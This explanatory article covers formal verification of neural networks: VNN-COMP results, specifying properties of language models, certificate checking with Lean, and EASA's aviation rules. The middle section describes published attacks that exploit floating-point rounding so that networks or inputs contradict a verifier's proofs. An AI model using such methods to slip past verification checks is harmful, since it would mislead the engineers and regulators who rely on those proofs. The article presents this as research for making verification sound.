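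Special training can make networks easier to verify but somewhat less accurate. One such classifier of small photographs labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved its answers robust for 66.0% when pixels could change by up to 2/255. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

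A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). On these benchmarks, at least, more sophisticated methods help mostly with proving that no counterexample exists.

### Properties of language models

A region around an image is easy to define, because a small change in the pixel values makes a small change in the picture. Regions are harder to define for text, where one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

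The output is just as hard to specify. The requirement that a device never treat certain readings as safe can be written as an inequality, h(x) ≤ 0. There is no such formula for "never gives dangerous medical advice", since the danger depends on the patient and on medical facts outside the network. If a second network scored the advice, the proof would cover only that network's scores. We can write down narrower properties, for example that a certain token's probability stays at or below 1% after each of a thousand prompts, but these cover little of what people want from a language model.

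The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP shows how much researchers currently have to simplify. Its proposers started with questions addressed to chatbots, some about medicine and some asking whether the user is talking to a machine. They reworded each question in several ways, partly with a language model, and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all versions of one question. The property to verify is that a small classifier with about 4,000 weights assigns every point in the box to the right class.

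The box leaves out rewordings that nobody generated, and it probably contains many points that match no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers. A verified classifier could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, as the proposers suggest, but the chatbot's answers would remain unverified.

### Exact proofs and rounded programs

Most proofs about weights assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

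Many verifiers deal with their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval is certain to contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that it need not contain the deployed program's answer. Consider the sum of 1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

| Order of addition | Verifier's interval (64-bit) | Program's result |
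|---|---|---|
| 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) | [1, 1] | 1 |
| (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ | [0, 16384] | 0 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 1. But if the verifier adds in the first order and the graphics card adds in the second, the program returns 0, which is outside the verified interval [1, 1]. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it only gives a tighter bound on the exact answer. The verifier would have to cover every order the hardware might use, which takes far more computation, according to Szász and colleagues.

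They also built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but differently on machines with a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks. They say their attack, unlike Jia and Rinard's, doesn't require the verifier and the deployed program to use different precision.

Both attacks depend on someone deliberately searching for a failure. An honestly trained network is safer if the proof leaves a margin for rounding error. In the toy example, the proven bound is 1 and the limit is 1.5, while rounding errors with 32-bit numbers of this size are around 10⁻⁷. There is no such margin when a property only just holds or when a network has huge weights that cancel. A verifier can build in the margin by bounding the worst possible rounding error. George and colleagues have proved rules in Lean for adding up these errors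 through a network, but applying the rules to a particular graphics card still requires assuming that they match its behavior.

Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be correct under the rules. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly in the specified region, and a fixed version of one inference library computes the output. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points but can't invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the software that runs the network.

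### Checking the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is harder to check. VNN-COMP has no answer key for most questions and penalizes such a claim only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false claim earns points. Two benchmarks help expose false claims. One consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

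Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and Agate, a new tool, gave 955. The count includes missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Some answers of "holds", however, were never meant as proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the largest and smallest outputs, and reports that the property holds if the estimates satisfy it. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

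A tool can instead return a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For the toy network, the certificate could consist of the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The checker confirms that each line is at or above its relu at x = −1, 0 and 1, which is enough because each relu is straight between those points. It then adds the lines and gets 1, which is below 1.5. The code that searches for the lines does not have to be correct, because wrong lines would fail the check.

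The correctness of a verifier's code matters more as AI writes the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP, was built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It gave no incorrect answers, but a competition can't rule out bugs in a large program, and few people would want to audit such code by hand.

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, uses Lean to check certificates. The intended theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate for a graph and a property, the function defined by the graph has that property. On 30 questions about a network for MNIST digits, TorchLean's own bounds proved at most 6. An outside tool running on a graphics card found bounds for 13, but these count as proved only once the Lean checker has replayed them.

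The checker also relies on assumptions. In this test it recomputed the bounds with the machine's own floating-point arithmetic, which is opaque to Lean's logic. TorchLean also has a model of 32-bit arithmetic written entirely in Lean, but it is slow. In one experiment, refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet, and its organizers describe them as a longer-term goal.

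### Which function did the verifier check?

A verifier usually reads an exported graph, such as an ONNX file, rather than the program that will run. One common way to export a model is to run it once and record the operations, but George and colleagues warn that this can miss branches. Suppose the program for the toy network returns 0 for readings above 100, which indicate a broken sensor, and h(x) otherwise. If an engineer exports it by running it at x = 2, the graph contains only h(x). With a = b = 1, a verifier would correctly prove that the graph's output at 200 is 200, but the program returns 0.

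People also change models to make them verifiable. One VNN-COMP benchmark is based on database software in which one network chooses which of several others to run. Tools couldn't handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network, and a proof about it doesn't cover the original design. In a benchmark on power grids, the specification format couldn't express sines or cosines, so the proposers computed the physical constraints inside the network. A mistake in that calculation would change the property being verified. A new version of the format, released in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and should make such workarounds less common.

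Changes after verification matter just as much, as the compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers showed. Equivalence checks can connect the verified graph to the deployed one if they are repeated after each change of compiler, library or hardware.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aircraft software normally follows development assurance, in which engineers trace code back to written requirements, but they can't trace a trained model's individual weights this way. According to 2021 slides in NASA's archive, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, considers existing development assurance methods unsuited to learning processes. Its answer is a new kind of evidence called learning assurance.

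Formal verification can supply part of that evidence. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the benchmark on the remaining life of parts. Its properties require, for example, that the estimate stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven tools each proved 45 of the 62 properties and refuted the other 17, so verification can also show that a model fails its requirements. But a proof about these weights doesn't establish that the training data were suitable or that the aircraft's computer runs the same function. The training process, the trained model and the deployed model therefore each need their own evidence.

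EASA developed its approach in concept papers, including *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems cooperate with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules on AI, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act.

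The rules are not yet final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, its category for advanced automation.
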